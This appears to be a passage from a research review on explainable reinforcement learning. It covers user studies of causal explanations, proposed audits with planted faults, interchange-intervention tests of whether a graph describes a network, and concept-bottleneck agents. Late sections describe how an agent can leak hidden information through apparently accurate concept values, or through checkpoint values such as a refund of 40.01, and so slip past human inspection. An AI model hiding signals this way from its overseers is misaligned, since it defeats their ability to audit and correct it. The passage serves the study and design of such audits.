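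The experiment is good evidence that these explanations help people predict this agent. It is less clear what participants learned about the agent itself, because the graph describes how depots, barracks and soldiers lead to victory, and anyone who knows that can guess the next move of any sensible player. An agent with an odd habit would have made a better test. Both causal conditions used hand-designed graphs, so the study could not compare such graphs with learned ones.

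### Explaining what an action makes possible

The researchers collected 240 explanations from 30 participants to find out how people themselves explain an agent's actions. Many mentioned a later action that the current one would allow, such as training soldiers after building barracks. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* adds this later ("distal") action to the explanation. It also takes the agent's reasons from a decision tree that imitates the policy, because explanations from the earlier model showed why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. So the explanations that improved the 120 participants' predictions did not give the agent's own reasons.

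In the follow-up, 90 participants each did three tasks built with StarCraft II, one without explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. They answered four questions per task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
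| Building together with the agent | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in every task, but they beat causal explanations significantly only in the building task. Causal explanations beat no explanation only in the fight, and in a second statistical test that difference was just short of significance (p = 0.056). The earlier result therefore did not clearly hold in the two new tasks.

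The question in the building task was also different. Participants had to choose their own next action to support the agent, and an explanation that names the agent's later action may largely reveal what help it needs. The researchers do not settle on a reason for the large gain. Because they changed two things at once, the result does not show how much of it came from the later action and how much from the decision tree. Ratings followed the same pattern. In the building task, 40 to 42 per cent of ratings for distal explanations were the highest possible, compared with 18 to 23 per cent for causal ones. In the other two tasks, only one of eight comparisons was significant.

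### Eight players and a learned graph

The CausalXRL study is the main one in which people used causal links an algorithm had learned. Zhang and colleagues recruited eight players with more than seven years' experience of strategy games and an average of over 1,000 hours of play. The players watched a clip of MicroRTS, wrote down the causal links they saw, and then compared their list with the graph learned from the same game. The paper reports only the players' comments, not how many links matched, so it does not show how far the experts and the algorithm agreed.

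Next, the players answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later. In one condition they saw a causal graph for the current situation. In the other they saw feature-importance scores, which measure how much each variable contributes to a prediction, and could look back at earlier states. All eight answers were correct with the graph, compared with four of eight without it. The same people answered different questions in the two conditions, apparently one in each. If so, four players got only the question with the graph right, and none got only the other one right. If the graph made no difference, the four players who got just one question right would all do so in the same condition one time in eight.

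The questions may also have favoured the graph. One asked which allied unit an increase in enemy Heavy soldiers would affect first, and a player could look for the answer among the arrows on the screen. Such a question tests whether people can read a correct graph but not whether they would notice an incorrect one.

The players gave the situation-specific graphs average ratings of 4.63 out of 5 for understanding, 4.38 for confidence in the agent, 4.00 for predictability and 4.75 for reliability. They did not rate the feature-importance scores on the same scales, so it is unclear whether these ratings are unusually high. The overall graph's lowest rating was 3.75, for containing enough information, and one player wanted it to show whether its links were positive or negative.

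The same player, E5, was puzzled by a loop in which allied Heavy and Ranged soldiers each reduced the other's numbers. After the experimenter explained it, E5 accepted the loop as a production trade-off. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users may need guidance. But the loop's two links disappeared from the overall graph under the strictest setting, so they were among the least certain. E5's initial doubt was what one would want from an auditor, and the explanation ended it without testing the links. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they did not design it for statistical comparisons.

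### Ratings of explanations for self-driving cars

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that explains a car's decisions without a fixed causal graph. CEMA goes back to a moment before the decision, simulates many ways the traffic could have developed, and finds which events correlate with that decision. It might explain, for example, that the car changed lanes because the vehicle ahead was slowing down.

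In a first survey, 54 people watched animations of four driving scenes and wrote their own explanations. Another 200 people then rated CEMA's explanations alongside the best-rated human ones. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's on a five-point scale, which was not a significant difference. When CEMA's explanations were not labelled, the human ones scored 0.22 points lower, which was significant. Half the participants answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before reading the explanations, and half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher among those asked afterwards, a small but significant difference.

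Participants did not have to predict what the car would do or find a mistake. A rise in trust is welcome if the car drives well, but the same explanations might also raise trust in a car that drives badly. The study did not test this, because in all four scenes the car made decisions that the researchers considered rational.

### The same people and two kinds of graph

No published study appears to have given the same people both an expert-drawn and a learned causal graph of the same agent. The nearest comparison does not involve an agent. In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning*, Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga (2024) asked people to judge causal graphs of five subjects, from football matches to violent reoffending. For each subject, experts drew one graph, an algorithm learned another from data, and the language model GPT-4 produced a third from the variable names alone. One subject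 had no real data, so its learned graph presumably came from simulated data. About 1,500 invitations produced 32 responses, and many respondents skipped the larger graphs.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the average accuracy ratings across the five topics were 65 for GPT-4's graphs, 61 for the experts' and 47 for the learned ones. Respondents rightly rejected some learned arrows, such as one from cannabis use to age, so people can spot an impossible link when the variables have familiar names. On the largest graph, with 56 variables, the learned and expert versions tied, perhaps because odd arrows are harder to find among so many.

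These ratings measure plausibility, since nobody knows the true graphs. The respondents preferred the graphs made without data. They also objected to some of the experts' arrows. One respondent called an arrow from COVID deaths to the uptake of second vaccine doses a reasoning error, and another could not make sense of it, although news of deaths could well persuade people to get vaccinated. Respondents would probably also object to a true but surprising link in a learned graph.

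### Why predicting or trusting an agent is not auditing it

A person can predict an agent's actions well and still miss what is wrong with it. Suppose a controller should open a relief valve at every alarm but fails to in one alarm out of 100. Someone who always predicts that it will open the valve is right 99 per cent of the time but never finds the fault. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) add in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so knowing the next action may reveal little about the goal.

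Even a false explanation can improve predictions. A person who believed that the game clock determines the number of supply depots in Build-Marine would predict that number quite well. The error would matter only if someone changed the game or the agent, which is when people most need an explanation.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people took part, with a 25 per cent chance of guessing a goal correctly. The study compared four kinds of explanation, none of which used a causal graph.

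| Explanation | Correct goal (%) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9 | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7 | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting influential parts of the screen | 22.5 | 3.23 |

People who read what the agent would do next had the correct answer to the question used in most prediction studies, but they identified its goal hardly more often than by chance. Their sense of understanding the agent was almost as strong as that of people who watched the videos. When they were very confident, they were right in only 21 per cent of cases. People who saw the highlighted images most often concluded that the agent trying to die wanted to eat dots, a mistake that would lead an auditor to approve an agent with the opposite of a sensible goal.

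Trust is also a poor substitute for an audit, because a good explanation should lower trust in a faulty agent. None of the studies of causal explanations above measured trust in both a sound agent and a faulty one, so none could test whether explanations have this effect.

### Experiments in which people look for a fault

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) also asked people to find something wrong, but without a causal graph. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, they trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients in a small game world, then moved, blocked or removed objects so that the agents failed or became inefficient. Seventy people watched the agents and tried to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions. About half also saw generated pictures of how the world should have looked for the agent to act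 correctly.

With the pictures, people found the cause in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent without them, and took about the same time. When the missing object was not essential to the recipe, they found the cause in 27 per cent of cases with the pictures and 3 per cent without. People who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the system, although they had just watched it struggle four times. They may have been rating how helpful the error report was. The fault lay in the agent's surroundings in every case, so the experiment tested whether people could diagnose a failure they already knew about.

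In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), the researchers trained two agents to play the video game Space Invaders and made one of them flawed by hiding its own ship from it. After 160 million steps of training, the flawed agent scored nearly as high as the normal one. The researchers had tried other flaws, but most were too obvious. For example, an agent that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding.

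Sixty people watched both agents and said which one they thought was faulty. They then studied 20 pairs of pictures, each showing a real moment and a changed version in which the agent would act differently, and answered again. They identified the faulty agent significantly more often the second time, whether the changed pictures were artificial or came from real games. In the artificial pictures, the faulty agent's ship never moved, which gave a clue to what the agent could not see. Unlike a real auditor, the participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty and chose the blind spot from a list of four.

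Smaller studies come closer to what an auditor does. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) had 13 graduate students search for the event that triggers a change in an agent's behaviour and then try to refute their own hypotheses. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked 29 people whether explanations contained invented content. In the case study *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), AI experts checked an agent's predictions step by step against common sense and found flaws in its model. *CausalChat* (2024) had people with no expertise in epidemiology correct the effects and directions of links in a graph about life expectancy. This task is close to auditing a causal graph, but the graph did not describe an agent.

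### Planting a fault in a causal model

These methods could be combined into a direct test of auditing. Researchers would prepare a hand-drawn and a learned graph of the same agent, using the same variables, and randomly assign each reviewer to one of them. They would introduce an error into some copies. For Build-Marine, they could delete the link from workers to money or add one from the clock to depots. They would check the other copies against the game's code and leave them unchanged. Reviewers would have to identify any missing or incorrect link without knowing how many errors to expect, and they could run a limited number of experiments in the game.

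A second version would put the fault in the policy, to test which kind of graph helps people find faults in the agent itself. The researchers could train an agent that cannot see its supply depots late in the game but earns about the same reward as a normal one. The graph of the game's rules is the same for both agents, so reviewers with only that graph would have to guess. A graph of the agent's behaviour might reveal the difference.

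The score has to include false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every model finds every fault. Suppose one group finds 80 per cent of the faults but also rejects 60 per cent of the sound models, while another finds 60 per cent and rejects 10 per cent. If one model in 20 is faulty, only 7 per cent of the models the first group rejects are faulty, compared with 24 per cent for the second group. Which group is preferable depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

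Some models should also contain links that are true but surprising, because learned graphs are supposed to reveal structure nobody had thought of. That advantage would be lost if reviewers deleted such links as often as false ones. Researchers should compare reviewers' verdicts before and after they run experiments, to see whether testing a link can change their first impression.

Such a test would need more people than the CausalXRL study. Researchers would need about 93 reviewers per group, each judging one faulty model, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of faults found, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Online studies have recruited that many, but experienced players or plant engineers are scarcer, so each would have to judge many models.

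## Tests of whether a causal graph describes the agent itself

The main drawback of imposing a causal graph on an agent is that the graph can describe the game accurately but misrepresent how the agent makes decisions. Experiments on the game won't expose this mistake, because every arrow in the graph matches how the game works. An explanation based on such a graph describes what an action tends to cause, and people will naturally take that as the agent's reason for choosing it.

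### Two agents and one explanation

Madumal and colleagues define explanations in the action influence model so that a program needs the graph, the current state and the name of the action to compute one. For a "why not" question, it also needs the fitted equations. The policy appears in their background on reinforcement learning but in none of their definitions of an explanation. Their computational evaluation compares the model with the agent's actions, but its stated aim is to find out whether the models are "faithful to the problem".

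Suppose somebody draws an action influence graph for Build-Marine, in which ordering a depot adds depots and depots allow more marines. Each depot has room for eight workers or marines. At minute six, a player has three depots, 14 workers and ten marines, so all 24 places are full. One agent, the planner, works out that it cannot train another marine and orders a depot. Another agent follows a timer, ordering a depot every two minutes and marines the rest of the time, so it also orders a depot at minute six.

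For both agents, the program answers that the agent ordered a depot to have more depots, because the goal is more marines. The answers must be the same because the graph, the state and the action are the same. The answer is correct about depots, but it explains only the planner's behavior correctly.

An experimenter can tell the agents apart by editing the game. If she removes six marines at minute six, the planner has free places and orders marines, while the timer agent still orders a depot. If she puts the marines back and sets the clock to minute seven, the planner orders a depot and the timer agent does not. The difference would matter if the game's makers doubled the number of places in a depot, because the planner would then build about half as many depots, while the timer agent would keep spending money on depots it didn't need.

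The explanation of the timer agent is a fair account of its training. Depots lead to marines, which is why the habit brought in reward and why the agent has it. But people who ask why an agent did something usually also want to know what it would do in other circumstances, and the explanation misleads them about that.

The "why not" explanations come closer to a claim about the policy. The published explanation about barracks implies that the agent would have built them with three depots instead of one. Anyone with access to the agent could test this by starting a game with three depots and seeing whether the agent orders barracks, but the definitions do not require such a test.

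### Training the agent on the model that explains it

Yu and colleagues reply that their explanations are more faithful to the agent's intention because they use "exactly the same model" to train the agent in Build-Marine and to explain it.

The policy is only loosely connected to the causal model, because it trains on steps that the model simulates but afterwards chooses actions without using the model. The same simulated steps could produce a planner or a timer agent, since both do well as long as places run out at about the usual time. Yu and colleagues' agent always built more depots as the game went on, as either kind of agent would.

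As long as the data are faithful to the graph, the arrows are the same for any policy, so the graph can't be used to tell the two agents apart. The causal chains do depend on the policy, because the program uses the policy to generate the actions that come after the one in question. If the timer agent went on to order workers and the planner ordered marines, their chains would differ. But two agents that take the same actions for the next few steps would still get the same chain.

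The strongest support for the view that the learned graph describes the agent is an error in the graph, which lacks an arrow from workers to money. Because of this error, the agent may have learned to treat workers as a pure expense. The graph would then describe the agent accurately even though it is wrong about the game. An experimenter could test this by adding the arrow, retraining the agent and checking whether it builds more workers.

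The connection is closer when an agent compares the model's forecasts before each move, as PoE-World's planner does. The agent acts on those forecasts, so changing a rule in the model can change its next action. The reply is weakest for Yu and colleagues' lunar lander, because they fitted its explanatory model after the policy had finished training.

Zhang and colleagues claim less for CausalXRL, whose graphs they call "human-interpretable causal surrogates of the trained policy's behavior". Such a surrogate can contain an arrow from the clock to the action, so it could in principle distinguish the planner from the timer agent, but only if the recorded games include moments when the clock and the free places call for different actions. If places always ran out in a depot minute, a graph with an arrow from either one to the action would predict the orders equally well. CausalXRL's accuracy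 scores come from graphs that include the action as a variable, whereas the MicroRTS graphs that the expert players read connect counts of units.

### Swapping a value inside the network

Editing the game can distinguish the planner from the timer agent, but not from an agent that looks up the planner's move for every state in an enormous table. The theorems that recover a model of the environment from a capable agent's choices can't distinguish those two agents either. To find out what an agent computes, an experimenter has to intervene inside its network.

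The usual test is the interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied it to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most later work has used classifiers and language models rather than reinforcement learning agents. For the Build-Marine planner, the test would work as follows.

1. Write the hypothesis as a graph. Depots, workers and marines determine the number of free places. The agent orders a depot if there are none and marines otherwise.
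2. Match "free places" to a part of the network, such as three units in a middle layer.
3. Run the network on a second state, called the source, and record the values of the three units. Here the source is also at minute six but has only four marines, so six places are free.
4. Run the network on the original state, called the base, which has no free places. Overwrite the three units with the recorded values and let the later layers finish the computation.
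5. Make the same swap in the graph. The number of free places becomes six, so the graph predicts an order for marines.
6. Compare the network's action with the prediction, and repeat with many other pairs of states. The share of pairs on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the network orders marines after the swap, the three units carry the number of free places or something that serves the same function. The rest of the network was still using the base, with its ten marines, so only the swap can have changed the order.

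The result depends on which pair of states the experimenter chooses. The timer agent orders a depot in both of these states, so exchanging values between them will normally leave that order unchanged, and the hypothesis fails. But if the source state came from minute five, the experimenter might unknowingly pick units that encode the clock. Swapping those would produce an order for marines, just as the graph predicts, and the experimenter would mistake the clock for the number of free places.

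Pairs in which the swap should change nothing provide little evidence. If the graph predicts a new action in only a tenth of the pairs, three units with no influence on the action still score 90 per cent. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* therefore looks at pairs in which the swap changes the output. Even a high score supports the match only on the pairs tested, as *PLOT* (2026) points out.

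### When a graph is an abstraction of a network

A graph is a causal abstraction of a network if it leaves out detail but still gives the right effects of interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

L is the network, and H is the causal model that supposedly describes it. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the model's variables, and ω translates an intervention i on the network into one on the model. For H to describe L, intervening on the network and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the model.

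A small network adapted from theirs meets the condition. It receives two pairs of objects, each written as 0 or 1, and has to determine whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both match or both differ. Its first layer computes a = |x₁ − x₂| and b = |x₃ − x₄|. Its output is

max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

where zero means "same relation". The proposed graph has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second does, and an answer that compares them.

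With the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches. So a is 1, b is 0 and the output is 0.01, which means the relations differ. If we replace a with its value from an input whose first pair matches, both a and the output become 0. The answer changes to "same relation", as the graph predicts. There are so few possible inputs that a reader could check every swap by hand.

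Networks that learn this task from examples rarely keep each variable in its own units. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network in which no set of units was found to match the graph until researchers rotated the coordinates of a layer. A rotation replaces the units' values with weighted sums of those values, much as m and n replaced the cart's position and velocity. If one unit held free places plus the clock and another held free places minus the clock, a rotation could separate the two quantities.

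*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns the rotation by gradient descent. It found perfect matches for whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another. Further analysis showed that the entailment variable broke down into parts that stored the identities of the words, so the perfect match did not establish how the network reached its answer.

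These tests normally start from a hand-designed graph. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes that the researcher supplies the causal model, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) says the researcher typically has to specify it in full. A learned graph could replace it if it also specified how each variable is determined by its causes, because the arrows alone are not enough to predict the result of a swap.

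### When the matching does the work

In 2025, researchers proved that this kind of test becomes empty if the matching can be as complicated as one likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that one can then match any algorithm perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
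- No layer loses information, so each internal state belongs to a single input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network and the algorithm give the same outputs when nobody intervenes.

Because each internal state identifies its input, a flexible matching function can recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and label the result "free places". After a swap, it can supply an internal state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The test then attributes to the network a computation that the matching function performed. In games where places always run out in a depot minute, even the timer agent could be mistaken for a planner.

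The researchers then trained matching functions of varying complexity. On the task with two pairs of objects, the apparent location of the network's variables depended on the function used. Linear functions matched the third layer much less well than the earlier ones, but a flexible function matched all the layers equally well. Flexible functions also scored above 80 per cent on networks with random weights.

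The same thing happened with language models that had to identify which of two named friends was receiving something from the other. The algorithm matched models with random weights perfectly, and the researchers could also fit it to two small trained models that had never learned the task. These models do not meet the fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs where the theorem does not apply.

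The theorem guarantees that a perfect match exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the learned match failed on the test sentences. An auditor should therefore learn the match on some inputs and test it on others that differ systematically from them.

The main reply is to restrict which matching functions are allowed. Geiger and colleagues define a network as carrying out an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of these functions. Most researchers allow rotations or other linear functions, partly because later layers can easily use a weighted sum of units. But some small recurrent networks store sequences in a form that linear functions cannot separate, so a linear test would miss variables that these networks use.

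One comparison favours linear matching. A language model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task with the two friends at around training step 3,000. The score under linear matching rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while an eight-layer matching function scored almost perfectly from the start. A near-perfect score before the model has learned the task cannot reflect what the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot justify this intuition formally, and they see no principled way to balance the simplicity of a matching function against its accuracy.

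*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear matching also has a weakness. It can join two unrelated directions in a network's internal state, where a direction is a weighted sum of units. Suppose a language model has a unit that stores the gender of a sentence's subject, as −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but has no effect on anything. Another direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Its value is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman".

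A matching function labels the diagonal between the two directions "gender". The sentences differ by 2 in the gender unit and not at all in the verb direction, but a swap along the diagonal adds 1 to each. The value in the verb direction rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model gives "the man" the verb "are". Under the usual test, this result would count as showing that the model computes the verb's number from the subject's gender, even though verb number doesn't depend on gender in English.

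The researchers found such a case in a real model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, when it added two-digit numbers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of examining the inside of networks, includes a plausible graph for this task, in which one variable records whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 gives 91 and requires a carry. Replacing the carry variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81, and a matching function only slightly more flexible than a rotation produced such changes.

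But when the researchers removed the two matched directions, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1. The matched directions could control the answer, but this is strong evidence that the model hardly relied on them to add. It is not quite proof, because networks can compensate for a missing part. A swap test on an agent should also check whether the agent still orders depots at the right moments after the matched part is removed.

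### Choosing among models that fit the same record

Several causal models may fit all the recorded data on an agent, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the corresponding question about explanations of networks in general. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose among such models. The procedure starts with a set of candidates that fit the data and finds an intervention for which their predictions differ, normally the lowest-cost one. It then performs the intervention on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining models. If the true model was among the original candidates, all the remaining models match its predictions for every permitted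 intervention within that limit.

A longer record cannot replace these interventions. Suppose two candidates fit everything the record could ever contain but disagree on 40 per cent of the permitted interventions. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any method relying on the record alone then has a worst-case expected error rate of at least 20 per cent across all the permitted interventions.

The researchers tested the procedure on networks that read images of three coloured digits, in which each digit's hue was correlated with its size. After training on 60,000 images, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels in 26 per cent of cases, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagree with shape-based ones. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what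 a network was responding to.

The guarantee fails if the true model is missing from the candidates. Suppose an auditor of a Build-Marine agent considers only the planner and the timer. The agent orders a depot at minute six with ten marines and no free places, but orders marines instead when six of the ten are gone. This rules out the timer, so the auditor certifies the agent as a planner. But the agent's rule might be to order a depot whenever it has more than nine marines. One more experiment, with twelve marines and plenty of free places, would distinguish this rule from the planner.

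In the study, when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, certificates about that unit could be wrong without any warning. Running twenty extra random interventions refuted 69 per cent of these certificates. This precaution takes little extra work and should help whether an expert or an algorithm supplied the candidates.

### Building the graph into the agent

Designers can also build an agent so that a chosen graph describes it. A network with a concept bottleneck first computes a set of named quantities, called concepts, then chooses the action using only those. Experts usually specify the concepts in advance. Zhang and colleagues mention an extension by Delfosse and colleagues, Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, in which concepts can be relations between objects as well as properties of single objects.

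For Build-Marine, the concepts might be free places, money and barracks. They don't include the clock, which seems to rule out a timer agent. An auditor can also overwrite the number of free places and see how this affects the order, without searching for a matching.

This assurance can fail because unlabelled information can leak through the concepts. Suppose training requires the network to get the number of free places right to within a few hundredths. The network could then output 6.00 most of the time and 6.02 in every depot minute, and the layer that chooses the action could learn to order a depot when it receives the extra 0.02. The concept would still be accurate by any ordinary measure, but the agent would be using the timer again. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training for reward favours any signal that helps, and the clock helps if the listed concepts omit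 something the agent needs.

An auditor can test for leakage by replacing the agent's estimate of each concept with the true value from the game before it reaches the last layer. If the agent's choices change, they depended on something besides the true values, which may be leaked information or errors in the estimates. Designers can make leakage harder by rounding the estimates during training. The agent may then earn less reward, and the size of the drop gives some idea of how much the list of concepts leaves out.

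Interchange intervention training trains a network to pass the swap test. In the version from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the designer decides in advance which part of the network will hold which variable. Deciding this in advance prevents anyone from adjusting the matching later to make the test succeed. The training program then carries out swaps and adjusts the network when its output differs from the graph's prediction.

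*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used the method on a network that predicts blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. According to the study, the graph is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network if the error on the swaps reaches zero, but different ways of assigning variables to parts of the network can give different results. Training measures the error only on the swaps it includes, so an auditor would still want to test new ones.

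This method trains the agent to match the graph whether or not the graph is true of the world, so the agent takes on the graph's mistakes. If designers imposed the learned graph of Build-Marine, which lacks the arrow from workers to money, the agent might never learn that workers pay for themselves. An expert's omission would have the same effect.

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that language models that take actions need built-in structure of this kind. Yang calls a model generatively interpretable if its computation passes through checkpoints that people can understand without further analysis and that later steps depend on. In Yang's example, a customer-service system states the refund amount as an explicit value, so that someone can check or change it before the refund is paid. Yang considers the single layer of checkpoints in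 a concept bottleneck insufficient for tracing a bad output to the step that caused it.

Yang would leave the computation between checkpoints opaque, because a network that had to give every direction a single meaning could store far fewer concepts. This is a reasonable compromise, but Yang argues for it without reporting any experiments. Yang's definition also allows leakage, since a refund of 40.01 could carry hidden information as easily as 6.02 free places.

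### Evidence for three claims

Explanations often mix up claims about the world, the agent's behaviour and the network's computation. An agent that looks up its moves in a table copied from a planner that counts free places behaves as if it counted them, without computing their number. If an agent is trained to follow a faulty graph, the graph describes the agent's computation correctly but not the world. The evidence needed depends more on which claim is being made than on whether the graph was hand-designed or learned.

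| Claim | Evidence for a hand-designed graph | Evidence for a learned graph |
|---|---|---|
| "The world works so" | Interventions in the environment that test the arrows and especially the missing ones | The same interventions, and a record of how much each supposed cause varied in the data; if an algorithm also learned the variables, a test of each name |
| "The agent behaves as if" | The agent's choices in edited states where rival rules predict different actions | The same, in states outside the games that produced the graph, with the action among the variables |
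| "The agent computes so" | Swaps inside the network with a restricted matching, tested on new inputs, and a removal test; for built-in concepts, a test for leakage | The same, with the graph fixed before the swaps begin and a mechanism for each variable, so that the graph predicts their results |
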